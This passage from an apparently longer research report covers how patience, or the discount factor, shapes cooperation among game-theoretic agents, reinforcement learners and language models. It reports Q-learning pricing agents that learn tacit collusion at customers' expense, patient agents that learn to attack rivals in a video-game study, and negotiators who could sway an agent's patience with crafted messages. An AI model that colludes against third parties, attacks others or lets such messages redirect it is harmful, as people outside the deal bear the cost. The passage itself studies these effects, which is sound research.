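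A binding agreement would remove the reason to fight. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) discusses a lottery in which each side's chance of winning equals its chance of winning the real conflict. In the example above, if neither agent needed to arm, a coin toss for the whole stream would give each an average of 5 in every round, including the first. But the loser would have to accept getting nothing from then on, and the winner would need to keep its weapons if the loser could rearm and fight.

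### When neither side knows how patient the other is

So far both players have known each other's discount factors. In *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, Cy Maor and Eilon Solan study players who know only their own. The game is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, so the grim-trigger threshold is (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or one third.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a probability q that its partner will play grim trigger, and that otherwise the partner will always defect. Cooperating in the first round costs the agent 1 in either case, because it gets 3 instead of 4 or 0 instead of 1. If the partner is playing grim trigger, the agent then gets 3 instead of 1 in every later round. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if

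2qδ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or q ≥ (1 − δ)/(2δ).

An agent whose discount factor δ is exactly at the threshold for cooperation must be certain that its partner will cooperate. At δ = 0.5 the agent needs that probability to be at least 50%, and at δ = 0.9 only about 6%. A more patient agent can more readily risk cooperating with a stranger, because one bad round matters less to it.

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 thinks there is a 40% chance that its partner's is also 0.5 and a 60% chance that it is 0.25. The agent is patient enough to cooperate, but it should not cooperate first. Maor and Solan describe an equilibrium in which it defects in the first round and cooperates in the second only if its partner cooperated in the first. A patient partner accepts a payoff of 0 in the first round by cooperating, and both cooperate from then on. This is worth 3 to the patient partner, compared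 with 2 from always defecting. An impatient partner could pretend to be patient, take 4 in the second round and get 1 in each round after that, but this is worth only about 1.08 to it, compared with 1.33 from always defecting. With these payoffs, any partner below the threshold of one third does worse by pretending than by always defecting.

The patient partner must know that the first defection is a test. If it played ordinary grim trigger, it would respond by defecting forever, and two agents willing to cooperate would never do so.

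Even small doubts can matter when both sides have them. Suppose each agent knows the other's discount factor to within a tiny margin and thinks it equally likely to be above or below its own. An agent at exactly one third cooperates only if certain that its partner will, but it sees a 50% chance that its partner is below the threshold, so it defects. An agent slightly above one third knows this and defects too, because a partner close to its own level is too likely to defect. The same reasoning rules out cooperation at successively higher levels until δ reaches one half, where a 50% chance that the partner cooperates is enough, so the threshold rises from one third to one half however small the margin.

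Better private estimates may therefore not solve the problem. Maor and Solan find that the original threshold approximately holds again if the discount factors are nearly common knowledge, meaning that each player is almost sure of them, almost sure that the other is almost sure, and so on. A public test result could achieve this if each agent knows the other has seen it.

### How AI agents could show their horizons

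An agent's claim to be patient is weak evidence, since an impatient agent that hopes to exploit its partner would say the same. The first-round sacrifice in Maor and Solan's example is stronger evidence, because only a sufficiently patient agent gains from it. But an agent could make that sacrifice and still cheat when more is at stake.

A partner may also be able to inspect an agent's software directly. Clifton expects that AI systems may become able to verify parts of each other's internal workings, and points to research on program equilibrium, in which programs can make their choices depend on each other's code. For a simple planning program with an explicit δ, the partner would need to check the number and confirm that the program it had inspected was the one making the decisions. It would also need some assurance that neither the operator nor the agent would change the program after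 the deal. A language model has no such number to read, so the partner would have to rely on tests of its behaviour.

Agents may not want to reveal their exact discount factors (δ). An agent with a δ of 0.8 gains if its partner knows that it is above the threshold for cooperation. But in Rubinstein's model, it would get a smaller share from a partner with a δ of 0.95 if that partner knew the exact figure than if the partner believed the agent was as patient as itself. An exact figure would also help an extortioner fit its strategy to the agent. A trusted inspector could avoid both problems by certifying only that the agent's δ exceeds the threshold for that bargain.

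The ability to inspect an opponent can also make threats more effective. Clifton compares this to the game of Chicken, in which a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. A driver has less reason to do this if the other can't see it. But agents that monitor each other closely may notice preparations for a dangerous commitment in time to avoid making one of their own.

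## Reinforcement learners trained with different discount factors

A reinforcement learner is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Its designer chooses its discount factor, δ, before training starts, so researchers can train otherwise identical agents with different values of δ and see how they treat each other.

### How Q-learning uses δ

Q-learning is one of the simplest methods of this kind. The program keeps a table with a row for each state, or situation it can be in, and a column for each action. Each entry, called a Q-value, estimates the total discounted payoff from taking that action in that state and choosing well afterwards. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a learner that remembers only the previous round has four states, one for each possible outcome of that round, and two actions, so its table holds eight numbers.

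In most rounds the learner takes the action with the higher Q-value for its current state. Now and then it acts at random, so that it goes on testing actions that look bad. Designers call this exploration and usually reduce it as training goes on. After each round, the learner sees its payoff π and the new state, and it updates the entry it has just used:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (π + δ × highest Q in the new state).

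The learning rate α sets how far one round can move the estimate. The discount factor δ appears only in the last term, where it weights the value of the next state. If δ = 0, that term disappears and each entry becomes a running average of immediate payoffs.

Suppose a learner faces a grim-trigger player with the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and both have cooperated so far. If δ = 0, the entry for cooperating again settles at 3 and the entry for defecting at 5, so the learner defects. If δ = 0.9, the entry for cooperating can rise to 30. The entry for defecting settles at only 14, because the learner gets 5 immediately and then enters a state worth 10, where its partner always defects (5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14). The learner only needs enough experience to find out that defecting leads to a bad state, and doesn't need to understand that its partner is punishing it. Unlike the opponent-shaping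 learners described earlier, it treats the other player as part of its environment.

### Cooperation among Q-learners and among people

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of Q-learners with people playing the same repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player got 50 for defecting on a cooperator, 25 for mutual defection and 12 for cooperating with a defector. The reward for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48, and the discount factor δ was 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95, giving twelve versions of the game. Grim-trigger strategies can sustain cooperation if δ is at least 0.72, 0.4 or 0.08 for the three rewards respectively, so cooperation can be an equilibrium in every version except the one with a reward of 32 and a δ of 0.5.

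For each version, the researchers trained 1,000 pairs of learners from scratch. Training stopped once neither learner had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in total. The learners then played another 1,000 rounds with their strategies fixed. For people, δ was the probability that the game would continue for another round. Some of the human data came from earlier studies, and 240 new participants played the versions that nobody had tested. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices, first for the learners and then for people.

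| Discount factor | Reward of 32 | Reward of 40 | Reward of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 / 8 | 0 / 21 | 3 / 45 |
| 0.75 | 0 / 19 | 0.4 / 60 | 31 / 68 |
| 0.9 | 9 / 36 | 39 / 80 | 66 / 89 |
| 0.95 | 38 / 52 | 55 / 83 | 60 / 88 |

More patient learners generally cooperated more in both groups. Across all the learners with a one-round memory, including runs with other learning rates and amounts of exploration, cooperation was about 9 percentage points higher for each 0.1 increase in δ.

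But the learners needed a much higher discount factor to cooperate than grim trigger requires. With a reward of 40, cooperation is possible in theory from δ = 0.4. At δ = 0.75, people cooperated 60% of the time, while the learners almost never did.

Doubt about the partner accounts for part of this gap. As in the earlier calculations, a player unsure whether its partner will play grim trigger or always defect should cooperate at first only if grim trigger is likely enough. With a reward of 40, the required chance of grim trigger is 27% at δ = 0.75 and 9% at δ = 0.9. The learners cooperated more than a tenth of the time only in versions where the required chance was about 16% or less. People cooperated 19% of the time even in a version where it was 81%.

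A learner starts with no knowledge of the game, and its first partner acts at random. Defecting earns more reward against such a partner, so the learner usually learns to defect first. Kasberger and colleagues point out that people, by contrast, arrive with a lifetime of experience cooperating and can guess what a partner intends.

The amount of exploration during training can also affect whether a given δ is high enough for cooperation. In the main runs, random exploration alone tested each table entry about 20 times. When the researchers raised this to 1,000, cooperation with a reward of 40 fell from 39% to about 20% at δ = 0.9 but rose from 55% to about 85% at δ = 0.95, so δ had a much larger effect. With a reward of 32, cooperation at δ = 0.95 fell from 38% to about 8%.

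### Patient learners that are easy to exploit

People who cooperated mostly used tit-for-tat or a form of grim trigger. Learners that kept the same partner hardly ever learned grim trigger. Some learned tit-for-tat, and others learned "win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. When one player cheats, two players using this strategy both defect for one round and then cooperate again. Cheating gains 50 − R now and loses R − 25 in the next round, so this mild punishment deters it only if

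δ ≥ (50 − R)/(R − 25).

The threshold is 0.09 for a reward of 48 and 0.67 for a reward of 40. For a reward of 32, no discount factor is high enough.

With a reward of 48 and a δ of 0.9 or more, the most common strategy was "win-shift, lose-shift", which cooperates only if both players defected in the last round. Two learners using it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they average 36.5 per round instead of the 48 they would get by always cooperating. About 56% of learners ended up with this strategy at δ = 0.9 and 64% at δ = 0.95, which is why cooperation falls slightly between these two values in the table.

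Kasberger and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose both learners begin by defecting in every state. Each keeps getting 25, and its estimated value of defecting after mutual defection may fall below that of cooperating, which it has barely tried. If both switch to cooperation at about the same time, both get 48, and the higher payoff reinforces the switch. Exploration may then fade before either learner discovers that it could do better by defecting in those rounds too.

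An opponent that always defects can exploit this. The learner cooperates with it every second round and averages 18.5, less than the 25 it could get by always defecting, while the opponent averages 37.5. These learners had stopped learning, so they could not adjust as a learner still in training might. Training with a high δ led them to cooperate with each other, but they did not learn to protect themselves from an opponent they had never faced.

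A longer memory had no consistent effect on cooperation. With a reward of 40 and δ = 0.9, the cooperation rate was 39% for learners that remembered one round, 42% for two rounds and 21% for three. With a reward of 48 and δ = 0.95, the corresponding rates were 60%, 49% and 46%. Kasberger and colleagues conclude that memory matters less than δ and the reward.

Changing partners made a bigger difference. When the researchers reshuffled groups of ten learners after each game, as experimenters do with people, cooperation stayed below 10% except at δ = 0.95 with a reward of 40 or 48. Win-shift, lose-shift disappeared, and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. An AI agent that deals with many counterparties is closer to this setup, so the rates for fixed pairs may overstate how much it would cooperate.

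### A language model that ignored the odds of another round

An earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2023), also included games between two copies of ChatGPT, using a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI has since replaced. The researchers told each copy to maximise its total payoff and gave it δ as the chance of another round. In each of the twelve versions of the game, 250 pairs played ten rounds without being told that the game would stop there.

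The *Online Appendix for Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT cooperated 75 to 82% of the time in all twelve versions, with no significant effect of δ. With a reward of 32 and a δ of 0.5, where cooperation isn't an equilibrium, ChatGPT cooperated 76% of the time, compared with 8% for people and 0% for Q-learners.

In this comparison, δ was part of the Q-learners' learning rule, whereas ChatGPT had already been trained and only received the odds of another round in its instructions. The result therefore shows that those odds had little effect on ChatGPT's choices, but it doesn't show how a language model trained with a low δ would behave.

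### Learned price-fixing

Cooperation between agents can harm others, as when two firms keep their prices high at their customers' expense instead of undercutting each other. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested whether Q-learners would learn to keep prices high without being instructed to or being able to communicate. Each learner set the price for one firm, choosing from 15 prices after seeing what both firms had charged in the previous round.

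The researchers measured collusion by profit, on a scale from 0% (the competitive level) to 100% (the monopoly level). With two firms and δ = 0.95, learners reached about 85% after hundreds of thousands of rounds. With three firms they reached 64%, and with four firms 56%.

Punishment kept these prices up. When the researchers forced one learner to undercut the other for one round, the other cut its own price in response, and both then returned to their old prices over roughly five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and typically reduced that learner's discounted profits by 3 to 4%. Calvano and colleagues never saw grim trigger here either. Learners that explore will eventually defect by chance, and two grim-trigger players would then be stuck in a price war.

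Collusion weakened steadily as δ fell. At δ = 0.35 the profit gain was only 16%, of which about 12% could come from the coarse price grid alone. Under grim trigger, the monopoly price can be an equilibrium only if δ is at least about 0.4, but profits began to fall when δ was still well above that level. Customers benefit when impatience stops these agents from cooperating.

Below δ = 0.35, however, the profit gain rose slightly again. Calvano and colleagues suspect this is because δ also affects how fast a Q-learner learns. A steady payoff of π is worth π/(1 − δ), so a single round's payoff makes up about α(1 − δ) of the updated estimate. With α = 0.15, this share is 0.75% at δ = 0.95 and almost 10% at δ = 0.35. An impatient learner's estimates therefore react more strongly to each new payoff, which can make it harder to learn from a rival that is still exploring. The profit gain also fell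 when δ was very close to 1, where Q-learning is known to work badly.

### Cooperation without foresight

A learner with δ = 0 gives no weight to punishment in later rounds, so it should never collude. But in a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learners chose how much to produce, myopic learners with no memory of past actions restricted output, and so raised prices, even more than far-sighted ones did. Calvano and colleagues, who discuss the study, doubt that this was collusion and suggest that the learners may have failed to find their best strategy.

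In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) identify a mechanism, which they call spontaneous coupling, that could produce such a failure. The two learners' estimates become linked although neither is trying to coordinate. This can happen between learners without memory, so it doesn't depend on punishment.

An example with δ = 0 shows how it could work. Two learners without memory play with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a learning rate of 0.1. Each keeps only one estimate for cooperating and one for defecting. Both have been defecting and getting 1, so their estimates for defecting are falling towards 1, while their estimates for cooperating are still at 2 from earlier rounds. Each learner switches to cooperation once its estimate for defecting drops below 2. They are likely to switch at about the same time because they have been getting the same payoffs.

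Both now get 3, so their estimates for cooperating rise towards 3. Their estimates for defecting stay just below 2, because neither learner is defecting. If one of them later defects at random, it gets 5, but this raises its estimate for defecting only to about 2.3, so it goes back to cooperating. Several random defections close together would raise that estimate above its estimate for cooperating, and the cooperation would break down. In Banchio and Mantegazza's model, too, the learners coordinate on the more profitable actions only periodically.

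The mistake lasts because each learner updates only its estimate for the action it took. If it also calculated the reward for the other action, it would find that defecting always earns more. *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, compares the two ways of learning. When learners gave no weight to future profits, those that updated their estimates for every action reached competitive prices. According to Kasberger and colleagues, the study's learners that updated only the estimate for the chosen action kept prices above the competitive level.

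More exploration can also help correct the mistake. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated algorithms operating batteries, which quickly learned seemingly collusive behaviour. They argue that such behaviour can come from imperfect exploration rather than excessive sophistication, and that a regulator could prevent it by intervening in the learning process. The memoryless learners that Calvano and colleagues tested in 2020 explored a great deal and earned only slightly more than the coarse price grid would explain. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) describes high prices as "spurious" collusion when they arise in markets where real collusion is impossible or can't be an equilibrium.

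Myopia therefore rules out cooperation that depends on fear of later punishment, but two poor learners can still cooperate by mistake. Such cooperation is fragile because nothing stops a better-informed player from taking advantage of it. *Collusion by mistake* (Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov) reports simulations in which some more sophisticated algorithms did so. Requiring pricing agents to be myopic would not guarantee competitive prices, and a firm whose myopic agent happened to be cooperating could not count on its partner to continue.

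Mistakes in early estimates can also lead learners to a strategy that does punish cheating. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that Q-learners training against themselves can learn win-stay, lose-shift instead of always defecting. The main condition, given in their slides for the same work, is that the learners start with sufficiently optimistic estimates. Learners with the same δ may therefore learn to cooperate or defect depending on their initial estimates.

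### Why patient agents attacked more

In the experiments described so far, more patient agents usually cooperated more. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, found the reverse in two simple video games, where agents with a higher δ were more likely to learn the uncooperative behaviour. The agents were trained with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network replaces the table.

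In the first game, Gathering, two agents collect apples that grow back after a while. Each apple gives a reward of 1. An agent can also fire a beam at its rival, and a rival hit twice disappears from the game for a fixed time. Hitting a rival earns no reward directly, but the attacker has all the apples to itself while the rival is gone. The rate of firing, the study's measure of aggression, was higher when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer.

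Leibo and colleagues think that patience made agents more aggressive because the benefit of an attack comes later. In an invented example, two agents sharing the apples each pick one every two steps, while an agent on its own picks one every step. Driving the rival away takes five steps, during which the attacker picks nothing, and the rival then stays away for 25 steps. The attacker gives up 2.5 apples during the attack and gains 12.5 extra apples afterwards. The attack is worthwhile if δ is above about 0.87 per step, so an agent with a δ of 0.8 does better to carry on picking.

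If apples are so plentiful that each agent can already pick one every step, an agent gains nothing at any δ by removing its rival. Consistent with this, even the patient agents in the experiments did not learn to attack when apples were very abundant.

The effect resembles the arming and conflict models discussed earlier, in which patient players invest more in taking the gains for themselves. But Gathering is also close to a prisoner's dilemma. Leibo and colleagues matched agents trained to be aggressive against agents trained to be peaceful, and when the payoffs formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. Why, then, did patience not lead to cooperation in Gathering when it did in Kasberger and colleagues' study?

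One likely reason is that the agents in Gathering could not remember who had attacked them. The network chose each action from what the agent could currently see, whereas the table learners chose theirs from what both players had done in the last round. Without memory of an attack, an agent can't play tit-for-tat, so a patient rival has little retaliation to fear. The later reward in Gathering also comes from the rival's absence, rather than from a partner who continues to cooperate, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

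Agents with larger networks were also more aggressive in Gathering, because aiming the beam at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. A patient agent with a small network could therefore look peaceful only because it had not learned to aim.

The result from the second game, Wolfpack, is harder to explain. Two wolves chase a prey, and when one of them catches it, every wolf close enough gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Cooperating means hunting together, and defecting means catching the prey alone. Wolves with a higher δ made more captures alone, though one might expect a patient wolf to wait for its partner and collect the larger reward. Leibo and colleagues offer no explanation for this. Larger networks, which made agents less cooperative in Gathering, made the wolves more cooperative, since hunting together takes more coordination than hunting alone.

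## Language models told how likely another round is

Language models have no preset discount factor, so researchers infer a model's patience from its choices. One method is to state the odds of another round in the prompt and see whether cooperation changes with them. If the model's only goal is to maximize its total score, which is the usual instruction in these prompts, its effective discount factor equals the stated probability of another round. Another method is to offer a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. The two methods can give different results, since a model may wait for a larger reward and still ignore a stated chance that the game is about to end.

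### Seven tournaments

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In most of them, models from OpenAI and Google played each other and ten programmed strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Each prompt gave the rules, the history of the match and the chance that the match would end after each round.

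The chance that the game ended after each round was 10%, 25% or 75%, so the effective discount factor was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if the discount factor is at least 0.5. At 0.25, defecting against a grim-trigger player earns about 5.3 points in total and cooperating earns 4, so a model trying to maximize its points should defect. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

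| Chance of ending | Effective discount factor | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 63% | 81% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 47% | 80% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | – | – | 2% | 96% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did roughly what the theory predicts and switched to almost pure defection at 75%. GPT-4o mini became more cooperative instead.

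Part of GPT-4o mini's rise in cooperation may come from the length of the matches. When the chance of ending is 75%, the average match lasts 1.3 rounds, so about three quarters of all choices are opening moves, compared with about a tenth when the chance is 10%. A model that opens by cooperating and retaliates later will therefore have a higher cooperation rate in short matches, even if its strategy stays the same. GPT-4o mini did retaliate in five cases at 75%. But a model maximising its score would not have opened by cooperating.

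GPT-4o mini's generosity hurt its survival. After each of five phases, strategies that had scored well gained copies and the others lost them. In the 75% tournament, GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase, and the final population of 24 consisted of 16 copies of Gemini and 8 of a version of tit-for-tat that opens by defecting. Yet the two language models' average scores differed by less than 2%, probably because Gemini's average includes the later phases, when almost all the players were defecting and earning 1 per round.

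Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Talking about the end of the game

The models also wrote a short reason for each move, nearly 32,000 in all. Two language models classified a random tenth of the reasons by whether they mentioned the horizon. In the 75% tournament, 146 of Gemini's 148 classified reasons mentioned it, compared with 3 of GPT-4o mini's 10.

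Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that this reasoning influenced the decisions. But a model can mention the horizon without acting on it. In one case, GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance that the game would end, then cooperated because doing so might build trust if the game went on.

The correlation between mentioning the horizon and cooperating also changed direction between tournaments. With a 25% chance of the game ending, Gemini cooperated in 63% of the cases where it mentioned the horizon and 82% of those where it didn't. In a tournament with a 10% chance of ending, where the researchers kept reintroducing a player that moved at random, Gemini cooperated in 93% of the cases where it mentioned the horizon and 14% of those where it didn't. Gemini may have written about the horizon when its partner was cooperating and about the partner when the partner wasn't. To find out whether the reasoning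 affects the choices, researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the choices change too.

### Random and fixed endings

People cooperate more when a game may continue at random than when they know its last round. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, repeated Dal Bó's experiment on this effect with six language models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Some games had a fixed length of one, two or four rounds. Others had a 0%, 50% or 75% chance of continuing after each round, which gives the same average lengths. With payoffs of 100, 65, 35 and 10, grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if the chance of continuing is at least about 54%, so among the random-length games, steady cooperation could be an equilibrium only at 75%.

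The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices. The last column averages the four models that are not versions of Claude.

| Game | People | All six models | Four models without Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one round | 10 | 16 | 9 |
| 0% chance of another | 9 | 33 | 9 |
| Exactly two rounds | 10 | 21 | 16 |
| 50% chance of another | 27 | 38 | 20 |
| Exactly four rounds | 21 | 24 | 18 |
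| 75% chance of another | 38 | 38 | 14 |

On average, the six models cooperated more under random endings, but raising the continuation probability from 50% to 75% made no difference. People responded to both the random endings and the higher probability.

The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Claude 3.5 cooperated every time when the chance of another round was 0%, but only 37.5% of the time when the game was exactly one round, although the two games are the same. Zheng and colleagues suggest that just mentioning a possible future in the prompt encourages cooperation. In their data this applies mainly to the two Claude models, and without them the effect of random endings nearly disappears. DeepSeek-R1 and o1, by contrast, almost always defected, even when the chance of another round was 75% and patient play could have earned them more.

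Other tests also find that models respond unevenly to the expected length of the game. In a repeated trust game, *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) varied the continuation probability from 0.70 to 0.95. Most models earned the most per round at about 0.925, where cooperation was also close to its peak. Above that, a longer expected future helped some models and hurt others. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with the 20 to 50% cooperation range it takes from human studies of the prisoner's dilemma. All twelve fell outside that range, either cooperating far more than people do or not cooperating at all.

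### What the model was actually told

Some apparent failures of foresight are faults in the experiment. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their earlier study, in which models played 15 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and cooperated 89 to 95% of the time through to the end. The earlier study compared this with constant defection, which theory predicts when players know which round is the last. But the prompts had never told the models how long the game would last, so they had no known last round to reason back from.

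The audit also found that a limit on reply length had caused some models to return empty answers. The program that ran the games had replaced these with fixed moves without flagging them, so some of the recorded choices were not made by the models.

A stated continuation probability can also mislead. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), the first 200 rounds are guaranteed, and after that the game continues with a probability of 0.75. Nothing reduces the value of the next round until round 200, so the incentives are much stronger than in a game that may end after any round.

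### A long future and a long memory

Cooperation between language models can collapse even when they are told that another round is very likely. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models whose weights anyone can download. Two or three copies of a model played one of four games for up to 500 rounds. The prompt told the copies that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another and that they should aim for long-term reward. The researchers varied how many past rounds the copies could see, from none to 80.

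In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the record of past rounds grew. In theory a longer record should do no harm, because a player can ignore what it doesn't need. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when the record covered two rounds and 21% when it covered 80. Anyone inferring patience from these choices would conclude that the model had become much less patient, though only the length of the record had changed.

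The decline was far from universal. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models almost always cooperated when they could see at least one past round. Most models cooperated much less when they had no record of past moves to respond to.

The content of the record mattered more than its length. In the trust game, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds visible but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation, and cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested. They suggest that one lapse in cooperation provokes retaliation, which stays visible for dozens of rounds and provokes more. When a copy of a model that saw 80 rounds played a copy that saw two, the first cooperated less.

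Asking a model to reason in writing before each move often made the decline worse. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time without written reasoning and 7% with it. Liu and colleagues note that models often list past defections in their written reasoning, which may make retaliation easier to justify.

### Training a model to write about the future

Liu and colleagues also measured how forward-looking the models' reasoning was by comparing the frequency of words about long-term benefits with that of words about past events and risk. With 80 rounds visible, this measure averaged 0.50 in settings where cooperation survived and 0.34 in those where it declined.

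To test whether this language mattered, they gave Mistral 7B extra training on forward-looking reasoning from one game, a public goods game. The trained model then played all four games. The table shows how much it cooperated when 80 rounds were visible.

| Game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85% | 100% |
| Public goods game | 50% | 100% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 17% | 96% |
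| Trust game | 35% | 100% |

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, especially since three of the games were not in the training material. But it doesn't fully separate looking ahead from being cooperative. Liu and colleagues selected the training examples for their reasoning style, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate whatever the odds. Lowering the continuation probability would help to distinguish these explanations, because a model that weighs the future should then start to defect. The trained model also played only copies of itself, so its perfect scores don't show how it would treat a partner that exploited it.

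### What ordinary training does

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then usually on examples of good answers, and often on human preferences or other rewards as well. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared these stages in seven families of open-weight models, again with a stated 99% chance of another round. When the visible record of past rounds grew from two to forty, average cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point in models trained only to predict text, 8 points in models also trained on examples, and 11 points in models that had completed the final stage.

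One of the games was a donation game for three players, in which each may pay a cost c to give a benefit b to each of the other two. If everyone pays, each player gets 2b − c. A player who refuses while the others pay gets 2b, and if nobody pays, everyone gets 0. Grim trigger therefore requires

δ ≥ (2b − (2b − c))/(2b − 0) = c/(2b).

In the study's versions of the game, this threshold ranges from 0.42 to 0.91, so 0.99 was always above it. Even so, the fully trained models cooperated only 9 to 12% of the time when they could see forty rounds, while the text predictors cooperated 53 to 54% of the time.

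The text predictors cooperated about half the time, and their rate hardly changed with the payoffs. Random choice would produce the same pattern, so the later training did not necessarily remove an ability to cooperate. The fully trained models responded slightly more to costs and benefits, but they mostly defected even though the future was long enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

The same study gave models identical records and varied only whether the prompt described a final round or a 99% chance of another. The prospect of another round raised cooperation in some games and models and lowered it in others. If the models reliably treated the probability of continuing as a discount factor, a higher probability would not have lowered cooperation.

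### Choices between sooner and later rewards

Researchers usually fit people's choices between sooner and later sums with the formula

present value = A/(1 + kD),

where A is the amount, D is the delay in days and k measures impatience. In their comparison with people, Rios-Sialer and colleagues put k at about 0.013 for humans and below 0.005 for the language models. At those values, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 today to a person and at least $87 to a model. If a round lasts one day, both have a δ of more than 0.98. Neither would be too impatient for grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma, so if a model with these preferences fails to cooperate, the cause probably lies elsewhere.

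But a single number may not describe a model's choices at all. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, varied both the delay and the extra amount offered for waiting. An agent with a constant δ that is indifferent between 1 now and 1 + r after d periods must have

(1 + r)δᵈ = 1, or r = δ⁻ᵈ − 1.

The premium r that an agent requires for waiting rises with the delay whenever δ is below 1. An agent with a δ of 0.9 per month requires about 11% extra for waiting one month and 88% for waiting six. For Qwen3-4B, a small model, the premium fell as the delay grew, even when the model reasoned before answering. No discount factor between 0 and 1 produces that pattern. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the premium did rise with the delay, though the model discounted only weakly over short delays.

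The prompt can also change how patient a model appears. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the difference between a model's choices under future-oriented and present-oriented instructions, called the "manipulability of time orientation". DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when the instructions favoured the future, but only partly adapted their choices to different people and places. When such models decided for themselves as AI systems, they tended to favour the future. An operator could use this flexibility to match a client's priorities. Someone negotiating with the agent might also exploit it by sending messages that make the agent more or less patient, then making an offer.

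### Changing patience inside the model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that determine these choices. They studied a version of Qwen3-4B that answers without writing out its reasoning first. A language model processes text in layers, each passing a list of numbers to the next. They copied some of these numbers from a run with one time horizon into a run with another and checked whether the choice changed. Using several methods, they found evidence that layers 17 to 35 influence the choice, particularly one part of layer 24.

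The researchers then added a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations at layer 22, which made long-term answers about 3.4 times as likely relative to short-term ones. Reversing the pattern favoured short-term answers. In open-ended writing, these changes shifted the model between dealing with urgent problems and planning strategically, but applying the pattern too strongly made its text worse.

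This technique, called steering, could change a model's patience without changing the game or the prompt, which a stated continuation probability can't do. So far the evidence comes from one small model choosing between short-term and long-term options. The same layers also carry unrelated information about how reliable a chain of reasoning is. Before using steering to study cooperation, researchers would have to check that it changes patience and not, say, general optimism or competence.

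A model's choices about money also don't necessarily predict how it will play a game. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates a discount factor, δ, from models' moves in three social dilemmas of up to five rounds. The method values each move as its immediate benefit plus δ times the value of the position it leads to. It separately estimates how much weight the model gives to others' benefit, how often the model looks only one step ahead and how often it repeats its last move, because any of these could make the model look impatient. For instance, a small contribution to a shared fund may come from selfishness, poor planning or a low δ.

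For the three models tested, preferences measured in standard questionnaires did not consistently predict choices in the dilemmas, but estimates from one dilemma helped predict choices in the others. The questionnaires covered sharing and the environment, not time, so the result is only a reason for caution about using the sooner-or-later choices above to predict behavior. It suggests that an agent's patience in bargaining should be measured by observing it bargain.

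### Hostile partners and threats

Cooperating with a hostile partner differs from giving in to a threat. In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues had four models from OpenAI and Google, including a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, play 20 rounds against a program that always defected. The models still cooperated 24% of the time, though each cooperative move earned them one point less than defecting would have and could not change what the program did.

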